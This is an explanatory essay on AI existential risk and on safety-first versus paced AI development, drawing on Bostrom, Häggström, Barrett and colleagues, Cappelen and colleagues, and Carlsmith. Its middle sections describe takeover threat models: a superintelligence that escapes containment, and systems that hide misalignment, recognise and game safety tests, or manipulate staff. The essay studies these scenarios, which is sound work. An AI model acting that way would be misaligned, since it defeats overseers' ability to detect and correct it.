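# The risk that powerful AI brings civilisational collapse, and the case for developing safety before capability

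## The claim that AI could bring flourishing or collapse

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do work for which people rely on intelligence. Since at least the 1960s, some people who think about the field have held that a sufficiently powerful AI could make civilisation flourish or bring it down. Some want to have the means of keeping AI safe before anyone makes it more capable, some would keep building at a controlled pace, and some think that building faster saves lives. Others regard AI as a normal technology that will spread gradually and that societies can govern much as they have governed earlier ones.

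### Collapse, catastrophe and extinction

Public argument about AI conflates several outcomes that would justify very different measures. If an engineered pandemic kills hundreds of millions of people, but governments, hospitals and trade rebuild within a generation, the world has recovered from a global catastrophe. If power grids, food supplies, courts and states fail in most countries and stay down for a long time, the result is civilisational collapse, which is a rapid, lasting and worldwide loss of the institutions, infrastructure and population on which organised society depends. The survivors may still rebuild, perhaps over centuries, but if they never can, the collapse is unrecoverable. If nobody survives, the outcome is extinction.

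An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future potential. Extinction and unrecoverable collapse both meet that definition, but a collapse from which people eventually rebuild does not. According to a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a collapse must be both global and irreversible to qualify. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, where civilisation stays intact but is locked into a terrible form.

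Writers use these terms differently. The review article *Extinction of the human species* notes that global catastrophic risk has no single crisp definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses four broad approaches to defining existential catastrophe, one of which counts only human extinction. Under that approach, an unrecoverable collapse with a few million survivors would not count, although almost everything would be lost.

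### From Joy's essay to the urn of inventions

The claim that AI could bring flourishing or collapse starts from the definition of capability as what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone wants it done. A system that can predict how a change to a virus alters the body's response helps both someone designing vaccines and someone trying to make a virus that vaccines do not stop. Faster science speeds up the development of both new medicines and new weapons, so a developer who wants only the medicines has to find a way to prevent the other use.

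Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a version of this worry to a wide public in "Why the future doesn't need us", an essay published in *Wired* magazine in 2000. His main concern, The Register (2000) reported, was destructive self-replication through advances in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought these technologies more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction because he expected that, unlike nuclear weapons, they would not require scarce materials or the resources of a large government. He also worried that computers would become more intelligent than people. His remedy was "relinquishment". A news report on the website of IATP, an American policy institute, quotes his proposal "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a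 precedent.

Two objections to Joy have lasted. The futurist Ray Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were abandoning bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that a ban on advanced AI would fail, since AI is easy to hide and has peaceful as well as military uses. Someone could agree with Kurzweil that stopping would do harm without agreeing with McGinnis that a ban would fail, or the reverse.

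In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the worry more generally. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. A ball cannot be put back, because an invention cannot be un-invented. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

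Bostrom's example of luck is the atomic bomb. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have the weapon. Suppose instead that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass were enough to make a bomb. To persuade his colleagues to keep quiet, he would have to tell them the secret. A government could close its physics departments, but scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could ban glass, but shards would still lie all over the landscape. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and do without electricity, and the authorities execute anyone they find with the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order break down entirely.

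By "by default", Bostrom means while the world remains in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. States cannot monitor people and intercept them closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that nearly everyone abhors. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary as widely as they do now, so a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of this condition. It therefore does not imply that civilisation is doomed.

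Bostrom also defines "devastation" numerically, as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The world could recover from that, so the threshold is well below existential catastrophe, for which he states a separate version of the hypothesis. He set it there because he wanted to know when people would have good reason to accept drastic changes such as far more surveillance, and he thought they would have such reason long before they faced extinction.

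Bostrom treats it as an open question whether the urn holds a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not. The record so far fits both his reading, that humanity has been lucky, and the reading that societies tend to find countermeasures in time. The remedies are dangerous too. The economist Robin Hanson has warned that stronger global governance could create a single point of failure, and a state with enough surveillance to stop every bomb-maker might be impossible to remove, which is one way Ord's dystopia could come about. A milder possibility, which Bostrom also mentions, is that a vulnerability closes once protection against the technology becomes affordable. The order in which inventions arrive therefore matters, which is the idea behind differential technological development, the proposal to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones.

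AI could itself be an invention that destroys civilisation. An AI that speeds up research also brings other inventions sooner, both beneficial and destructive, while laws and treaties keep changing at the same rate as before.

### Frontier models, alignment and self-improvement

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 these models are general-purpose, so a single model can hold conversations, analyse documents and images, write and run software, and carry out tasks of many steps with tools that its developers connect to it. This is a quick change from 2023, when *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) described the leading models as inconsistent in reasoning and generally not much use for practical tasks. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) includes a small comparison over time, in which language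 models extracted arguments from summaries of interviews. Two human reviewers were fully satisfied with 98 of the 109 arguments produced in November 2025, and with 196 of 200 in June 2026. Part of that gain came from the researchers improving their instructions, and the models were cheaper or older than frontier ones, so the figures are weak evidence of what the best models could do.

An AI system's capabilities do not determine how it will use them. Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. An aligned system can still cause harm through misuse, for example by doing what a terrorist intends. Writers on the subject care most about aligning superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, because people would find it hard to check or stop.

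They also worry about how quickly such a system could arrive, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Burden traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good was therefore already describing an enormous benefit that depends on alignment.

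Whether the loop explodes depends on how the length of each round changes. If the first round of improvement takes time $T$ and every later round takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before, then for $r$ below 1, infinitely many rounds fit into a total time of $T/(1-r)$. With a first round of twelve months and each round half as long as the last, that total is two years. If $r$ equals 1, progress is steady, and if $r$ is above 1, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress slows down. Sceptics expect something like the slow case, pointing out that science already uses ever more resources for roughly constant output and that data centres take years to build. This arithmetic cannot settle the question, because nobody has yet measured $r$ for a fully automated loop.

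### What people mean by "safety first"

The phrase has at least three uses, and people who accept one of them often reject another.

For some, developing safety before capability means learning how to control a powerful system before learning how to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first aimed to build advanced AI. Burden recounts that Yudkowsky worked out a framework for making such an AI "Friendly", or benevolent towards humanity, long before any existed. His institute later shifted from trying to create advanced AI to working on the safety problems it would pose.

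For others it means safety by design, or making a system safe through its basic construction rather than relying on safeguards added later. The AI researcher Yann LeCun takes a similar view in one of the interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed. He would build systems around explicit objectives and guardrails, such as obedience to humans, and he compares this work to the development of turbojets. Engineers had no general theory of jet safety at first, but they refined their designs over decades, and making the engines better also made them safer. Someone who holds this view can put safety at the centre of the work and see no reason to stop developing AI.

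Under the most demanding policy, called safety-first development, developers should not increase capability until the means of keeping it safe exist and someone has shown that they work. A company can fund safety research and design its systems with care while it trains a more capable model, but this policy would forbid the training if the evidence were missing. Its effect depends on how much evidence it requires. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than anyone can build a perpetual motion machine. If the policy requires a guarantee and he is right, a halt meant to be temporary would become a permanent ban.

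### Where optimists and pessimists part

Koçak and colleagues tried to find out which beliefs divide the two sides. They first circulated the study in December 2025, and the September 2026 revision covers almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Language models summarised each guest's statements about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summary down into conclusions and their supporting premises. Two models did this independently, and a third checked their work against the source and decided the final version. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also supplied premises that speakers had taken for granted, which about three-quarters of the conclusions needed.

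The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, left out pairs from the same person, and used the models to check whether one speaker could consistently hold both conclusions in each of the remaining 9,182 pairs. The models judged 7,526 pairs inconsistent. For these, they identified the premises that clashed and marked a clash as a root unless settling another clash would also resolve it. The expected share below is the share each kind of premise would have if speakers clashed over it in proportion to how often they used it.

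| Kind of premise | Expected share of root clashes | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The two sides mostly agree about the present and about what would be bad, but they disagree about how AI works and what it will do. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. In the models' analysis, their whole disagreement comes down to three questions: whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures holds for a disaster that allows no second chance. Koçak and colleagues sum up the wider debate as emergence versus design. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact that its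 makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists tend to see it as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what people can foresee.

One interviewer chose the guests, so the counts describe his programme, not expert opinion at large. The study also sorts people by their attitude to existential risk, which can hide a great deal. One optimistic argument, for example, is that AI could not survive without human infrastructure, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would live on. This is optimism only about extinction, and it is compatible with collapse. The finding on values could be wrong if speakers leave their values unspoken. The researchers respond that their method recovers unspoken premises and that a separate months-long exchange between opposing experts pointed the same way. But agreement that extinction would be terrible does not settle how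 much anyone should give up to make it less likely.

The dispute over safety-first development is about how AI could cause a collapse, how likely that is, and whether anyone can design safety before the capability exists. The podcast guests disagree about how fast decisive capability could emerge, and about whether the danger comes from people who misuse AI or from systems that act on their own. LeCun's example of turbojets suggests that engineers learn safety by building, while Yampolskiy doubts that any amount of building would be enough.

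The remaining two questions concern policy more than prediction. The first is what a delay is worth. Five of the guests argued that advanced AI would help humanity escape nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and other threats. If they are right, waiting would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, as Kurzweil said of cancer research. The second is whether restraint would hold under competition. In Bostrom's default condition, nothing reliably makes rivals cooperate, and a developer who stops alone may give the lead to one who continues. The answers affect one another, so someone who thinks collapse is likely may still oppose a pause if she thinks that researchers can learn to control powerful systems only by working on them, or that only careful developers would observe the pause.

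## The case for putting safety before capability

Someone can want safety to come first without believing that AI will probably bring civilisation down. Engineers usually learn from failures, and the worry is that a failure of very capable AI could leave nobody in a position to learn. The argument has four steps:

1. The more capable an AI system is, the more damage it can do when it fails.
2. Once civilisation has collapsed, nobody can go back and correct the mistake that caused it.
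3. Working out how to keep a system safe takes time, and money cannot fully replace that time.
4. The order in which safety and capability arrive therefore matters more than the speed at which they arrive.

Justifying a policy of holding capability back also requires assuming that holding back is possible and that the harm avoided by waiting outweighs the benefits lost.

### Damage that grows and mistakes that stay made

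A program that only answers questions can mislead its users, but a system that writes software, moves money and hires contractors can do most of what a person with those powers could do, and faster. Harm can happen without anyone intending it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for controlling mice modified mousepox and accidentally created a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

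Greater capability raises the maximum damage that an AI failure can do. The expected damage could still fall, because capable systems also strengthen defences. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give a reason to expect destruction to stay ahead of protection. They compare protection to hitting the bullseye in darts. A bullseye that covers a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard to hit as the target, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. The comparison fits defences that have to stop one particular attack better than it fits measures like clean water, which protects people from diseases that nobody has identified.

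The claim that a collapse cannot be corrected is harder to dispute. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car crashes by living through many of them. Bostrom argues that this approach cannot work for existential risks, because nobody could learn from the error. This is true by definition for extinction and unrecoverable collapse. After a milder collapse, the survivors' descendants might learn from it, perhaps centuries later.

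But the finality of a collapse gives developers much less reason to stop early if smaller failures come first. Investigators made flying safer by studying crashes that did not threaten civilisation, and AI developers could likewise learn from disasters that kill hundreds or thousands. So anyone who argues for safety first because a collapse would be final also has to argue that such warnings will not come, or that people will ignore them.

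### Time, money and order

Of the four steps, the one about time and money has the weakest support. Some safety work is clearly sequential. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a system behaves after a year of use has to wait a year. Safety measures also depend on programmers, regulators and people who operate physical switches, and Cappelen and colleagues think there is a realistic limit to how reliable such people can become. Hiring more of them would not obviously raise that limit.

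In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe how a team of four spent twelve weeks on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case was for an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. The team could not justify the original deployment, so they added controls and changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in the controls and evidence that a later deployment would need. A short trial by a small team shows little about what a rich company could do in the same time. But the team was delayed partly by a lack of evidence about new controls, and people can collect that evidence only after they build and run the controls.

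AI itself is the best hope of using money to shorten the time safety work takes. A company that could run thousands of competent AI researchers might finish decades of safety work in months, and some developers have planned on something like this. Barrett and colleagues call the plan questionable unless the people who make the decisions end up understanding the results. If they are right, safety work can go only as fast as people come to understand it, and buying more computers does not speed that up much.

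Developing safety before capability can remove a period of danger that changing the overall speed of progress cannot. Suppose dangerous capability is twelve years away and the means of controlling it are twenty years away. The world would then spend eight years exposed to a capability it could not control.

| Change | Capability arrives | Control arrives | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 12 | Year 20 | 8 |
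| All research stops for five years | Year 17 | Year 25 | 8 |
| All research runs twice as fast | Year 6 | Year 10 | 4 |
| Only capability research slows | Year 20 | Year 20 | 0 |
| Only safety research speeds up | Year 12 | Year 12 | 0 |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a pause gains nothing if it also stops safety research. They also show that if capability is going to arrive first anyway, faster progress on everything helps by shortening the dangerous period. The table is also based on the assumption that safety researchers can make progress without the more capable systems, which many people who favour building at a controlled pace deny.

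The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues more generally that speed matters less than it seems. *Differential technological development*, a short introduction on the EA Forum, quotes his example: if the world of 1900 had magically replaced the world of 1800, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but in the long run all the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. Progress has physical limits, so people in the distant future will reach roughly the same level either way, provided that nothing destroys civilisation first. This argument persuades only someone who cares a great deal about the distant future, because a hundred-year delay matters enormously to the people who would die in the meantime.

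### Differential technological development

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, his name for the policy of changing the order in which technologies are developed. He proposed it because he thought that a technology that is feasible and commercially attractive is probably impossible to prevent. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but if tiny robots could copy themselves in the wild, a single breach of a ban on them could wipe out humanity. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom's version of the policy favours beneficial technologies in general, and protective ones above all. In biotechnology, for instance, governments would support vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and would delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

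His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defends the idea against people who think that technology follows its own course. He accepts that humanity may eventually obtain every important capability that is possible, as long as research does not effectively stop, but argues that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also explains why well-meaning people build harmful things, in a passage that *Differential technological development* reproduces. Suppose an invention brings its developers a small benefit but does everyone a larger harm. A country that expects others to develop it anyway may decide to take the benefit, and if every country reasons this way, the harm occurs.

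Ord argues more modestly in *The Precipice* that preventing a risky technology may be too hard, but that speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones could still lower the risk. A government could do this without banning any technology.

The principle does not settle whether to speed AI up or slow it down. In 2002 Bostrom argued for getting superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and help people build defences against nanotechnology, and because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. (His later book dwelt on those dangers, and in 2026 he shifted his emphasis again, towards the downsides of waiting.) In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) objects that if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, getting it early makes matters worse. He wonders whether people simply classify technologies by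 what frightens them at the time, which in 2002 was nanotechnology.

Nielsen gives other examples of technologies that are hard to classify as protective or dangerous. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. Bostrom has warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, while others consider geoengineering a remedy for climate change. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a front-door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

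Safety-first development applies the principle within AI. It treats research on controlling systems as protective and training more capable ones as dangerous, but even this distinction is unclear. Companies use human feedback to train models to behave as people want. Sterri and Skjelbred point out in *Automation and Its Discontents* that such alignment methods were arguably crucial to making the models reliable enough to sell. If so, safety research helped fund the next increase in capability.

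### "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make the strongest claim, that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They propose a treaty similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would agree not to build superintelligence. They would also forbid work that brings it materially closer, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it.

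Barrett and colleagues used the book to test their method under extreme uncertainty. They turned one interpretation of the book into a safety case in reverse, whose main claim is that building superintelligence with current techniques causes a civilisational catastrophe. That claim holds only if four others are all true.

| Claim | What it means | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | More computing power and data will take current techniques to superintelligence, with no barrier in the way | Rising test scores from one generation of models to the next |
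| Unaligned | Developers can neither specify nor inspect the goals that training produces, and a system with almost any goal has reason to seek power | Experiments on simple trained agents, and theory |
| Overpowers | A misaligned superintelligence gains a decisive advantage and escapes containment | Analyses of routes such as hacking, finance and human helpers |
| Irreversible | The first lethal failure is final, and the system hides its misalignment until then | Logic, and signs that current models can recognise their situation |

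Developers train a model by automatically adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it, so it may learn a goal that merely coincides with the intended one during training. In experiments that Barrett and colleagues cite, agents trained in simple environments such as the video game CoinRun pursued a different goal once conditions changed. Whether this carries over to large language models is contested. A system could also cause catastrophe without being hostile to anyone. In an example Bostrom gave in 2002, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked.

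All four claims have to hold, so refuting any one of them defeats the conclusion. Current evidence bears most directly on whether superintelligence is reachable, though Barrett and colleagues warn that the past trend may not continue that far. The book goes beyond ordinary engineering caution by claiming that training produces the wrong goals and that the system conceals them. If misaligned systems were detectable while they were still weak, developers could find the fault, fix it and try again, as they do with other engineering problems.

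The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites a growing number of cases in which current systems behaved in badly misaligned ways despite their developers' efforts. These cases support the claim that training produces the wrong goals, but they also show that people can still catch misalignment in these systems. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on people losing that ability at some higher level of capability, which nobody can test until such systems exist.

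The case for the treaty depends on two more claims: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that states must adopt it now. According to Barrett and colleagues, the book argues for these far less fully. The book's framing also leaves out other training methods that might produce safer systems, and disasters that people could cause with AI well short of superintelligence.

A reader can doubt the title and still want safety to come first. Suppose, for illustration, that she gives each of the four claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming in each case that the ones before it are true. She then puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.8 to the power 4, or 41 per cent. A second reader, who gives each claim a 50 per cent chance, puts it at 6 per cent. Neither believes that everyone will die, but either might think the gamble unacceptable. Whether it is unacceptable depends on how much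 risk is too much and on who gets to decide.

### Who has to prove it, and who has to agree

Häggström begins by asking the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, and no sane passenger would agree. Häggström compares this with the decision that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, faced in August 2025 over whether to release the model GPT-5. He sees three differences. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, far more is at stake in it, and the taxi driver asked his passengers first, whereas Altman did not ask the people his decision could affect.

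Bostrom thinks the first atomic test is a striking precedent. Before the test, some of the physicists who built the bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and concluded that this was very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that people created, because a risk depends on what people know at the time.

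The precedent is a little weaker than it looks. The report that Häggström quotes is dated 1946, so its last sentence records what the physicists still thought unsettled after the test. It does not show that anyone read that sentence and went ahead anyway. The physicists were also right, and they had a definite question that they could study using known physics. Häggström finds the same tone in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where OpenAI wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that understanding these risks would take further research. Unlike the physicists, OpenAI had no comparable calculation to rely on.

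His main proposal is to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system. He judges the current risk to be in double-digit percentages but concedes that others can contest this. The evidence is too poor to prove either danger or safety, so requiring developers to prove safety would stop development that would continue if critics had to prove danger.

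Häggström thinks developers have failed to meet this burden because their tests cannot meet it. No finite set of tests covers every situation a system will encounter. A system that can recognise a test may hide what it can do, so developers can trust the results only if they already trust the system. Testing also exposes staff to a system that might manipulate them. These objections apply to testing a finished model from the outside, and a developer might still meet the burden with a design that people can analyse in advance.

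Even if developers proved that their AI was safe, that would not settle whether they had permission to build it. In medicine, each patient may refuse treatment. Häggström observes that progress would halt if every person on Earth could veto a new technology. But if people cannot opt out, "informed consent" is the wrong term. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is the central campaign issue and voters are well informed. This would be better than asking nobody, but it would still leave most of humanity without a vote. People in India or Nigeria, for example, cannot vote in an American election, though they would share the consequences.

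Häggström discusses how much risk is too much using the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter", which means the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent, reasoning that plenty of other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. Häggström doesn't give a figure for himself, but says it is far below his estimate of the present risk.

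He does warn against applying the 2 per cent figure to each release separately. If that risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for OpenAI's next model, and for every new Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries a separate 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving $n$ releases is $0.98^n$. That is 50.3 per cent after 34 releases and 49.3 per cent after 35, when extinction becomes more likely than survival. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2 per cent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,700.

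The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, but they could share a cause. If there is a 2 per cent chance that current methods are fatal, and otherwise every release is harmless, the total risk stays at 2 per cent however many models appear. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases, and later models may be more dangerous than earlier ones. The warning applies to a regulator or company that approves each model separately without adding up the risks, not to Aaronson, whose 2 per cent covers AI development as a whole.

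### Chalk for a falling climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that AI threatens humanity but argue that safety work may make the threat worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. She will break a few bones if she falls now but may die if she falls from higher up, so the responsible thing to do is to refuse.

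Cappelen and colleagues apply this argument to AI with four assumptions. The first is that a safety failure is certain to happen, meaning something like an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be. The third is that safety measures postpone the first failure while capability keeps growing, so AI will be more powerful when the failure happens. The fourth is that people should not do something they expect to make things worse. They do not extend the argument to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later.

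Cappelen and colleagues discuss several replies. The first is the optimist's, that failure is not certain because safety may improve faster than danger grows. If the chance of failure stays at 2 per cent a year, failure becomes almost certain in the long run. If it starts at 2 per cent and halves every year, the yearly chances add up to only 4 per cent, and there is about a 96 per cent chance that the failure never happens. The optimist therefore needs the risk to keep falling. Cappelen and colleagues answer that human fallibility keeps the risk above some minimum, and that even if AI itself provides the protection, one moment in which the power to harm gets ahead would be enough. A minimum risk does make failure inevitable eventually, but if it is one in a million a year, failure would probably take a very long time to happen, and they do not show that the minimum must be higher.

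Another reply is that the severity of the first failure is the wrong measure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but you should still save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but respond that an AI catastrophe is not certain, as the later bombings are, and that safety measures might bring it closer by attracting investment. Both points are fair, but if the catastrophe is not certain, safety work might be what prevents it. They call the overall effect complicated, which is a much weaker conclusion than the verdict on the climber.

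One could also reduce the harm when something goes wrong, with nets for the climber or limits on how far an AI failure can spread. They concede more here, objecting to ordinary measures of this kind only if they encourage people to build more powerful systems faster. They even allow that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, since handles make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

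The argument does not work as an objection to safety-first development. It applies to safety work done while capability rises, but someone who holds the safety-first view would also refuse to give the climber chalk, and would keep the climber on the ground until there was a rope. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on certain AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument. The argument is stronger against a company that funds safety research, grows more confident as a result and therefore trains a larger model.

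Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein have made the related argument that if safety work prevents small accidents, the public will never be frightened enough to support a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred, who are sympathetic to a ban, doubt that it is permissible to let people come to serious harm for a distant and uncertain benefit. They also doubt that allowing accidents would lead to a ban. An accident would have to be frightening enough to move governments but small enough to recover from, and companies could present it as a fixable glitch. If dangerous systems behave well until they are powerful, there may be no such accident.

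### Is this just the precautionary principle?

In its crude form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity until somebody has proved it safe. Nobody could have proved in advance that electricity or aircraft would do no great harm, so a society that followed the rule strictly would have neither. If the case for putting safety first is only this rule applied to AI, the argument is far too broad.

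Defenders of putting safety first accept some risk. Häggström would not object to a driving manoeuvre, or to GPT-5, if the chance of disaster were $10^{-30}$. He remarks that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Bostrom rejects the rule of choosing whatever has the best worst case, because it would have us assume that humanity is doomed whatever we do, and so simply enjoy the time we have left. He suggests maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one that avoids existential disaster. Under that rule, a risky technology can be worth having if it lowers the total risk.

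If the risk from AI is several per cent, the case for putting safety first doesn't depend on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, or on appealing to future generations. The disagreement is then about whether the risk is that high. By the tiny-probability calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or 10 billion if Bostrom's cautious estimate of $10^{16}$ future people replaces the present population. Häggström takes the first figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether such calculations make sense. He calls the appeal to future generations an impractical detour.

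The four steps exclude most technologies, because the argument applies only where a single failure could be both worldwide and final. Bigger aircraft have worse crashes, but people can still redesign the next aircraft after a crash. A harmful drug can be a tragedy, but regulators can withdraw it. The short list of technologies that remain includes engineered pathogens, nuclear arsenals and perhaps superintelligence.

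The objection does succeed against the policy if "shown to work" means the confidence that regulators demand of an airliner. Regulators often approve systems that do not exist yet, but they rely on earlier systems of the same kind, tests of components and well-established theory, as Barrett and colleagues explain. Superintelligence has no predecessors and no mature theory, so nobody can check the arguments for its safety or its danger against experience. Developers might therefore never reach the required confidence, and the policy would become a permanent ban, just as it would if it required the guarantee that Yampolskiy thinks impossible. Such a ban would carry its own risk, because by Bostrom's definition a humanity that permanently stopped developing its technology would already have suffered an existential disaster.

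## The case for building AI at a controlled pace

Many people who fear losing control of AI still do not want a halt that might never end. They would let capability grow, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up, an approach usually called pacing. By the end of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both supported some version of it.

### Safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint

Building advanced AI safely depends on three abilities, according to Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but he wrote the essay for himself and not for the company.)

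- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step in capability involves.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer development, or hold it back, when safety requires it.

If any one of these is weak, the others have to make up for it. Suppose that making the next generation of models safe would take eighteen months of work, and that competition allows six. Either the safety work has to go three times as fast or developers have to delay the models by a year. If evaluation is also poor, developers cannot tell whether they need six months or eighteen, so they must either wait the full eighteen or proceed without knowing whether the models are safe. Good evaluation does not help a company that is unable to stop, because the company could not act on the results. Carlsmith hopes that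 AI systems will do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but even those systems would need time.

Some opponents of restraint admit that humanity might have to slow down to survive. If it does have to, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He most firmly defends "building the brakes", or making it possible to slow down later if the evidence gets worse. This is easier to accept than slowing down today, because even people who think the present speed is fine can support it.

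Carlsmith would apply restraint again at each new level of capability, rather than in one long pause after which the race resumes as before. There would be rules for stopping ("red-lighting") and rules for going ahead once a developer has met the standard ("green-lighting"). He thinks a perfectly coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence by at least a few years, despite missing its benefits in the meantime.

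### How far restraint could go

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, each hunter does best to join the hunt if the others join and to go off alone if they don't. In his example, a country faces a 10 per cent risk of human extinction if neither it nor its rival rushes to build superintelligence, 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence while the rival holds back, and 60 per cent if the rival builds it first.

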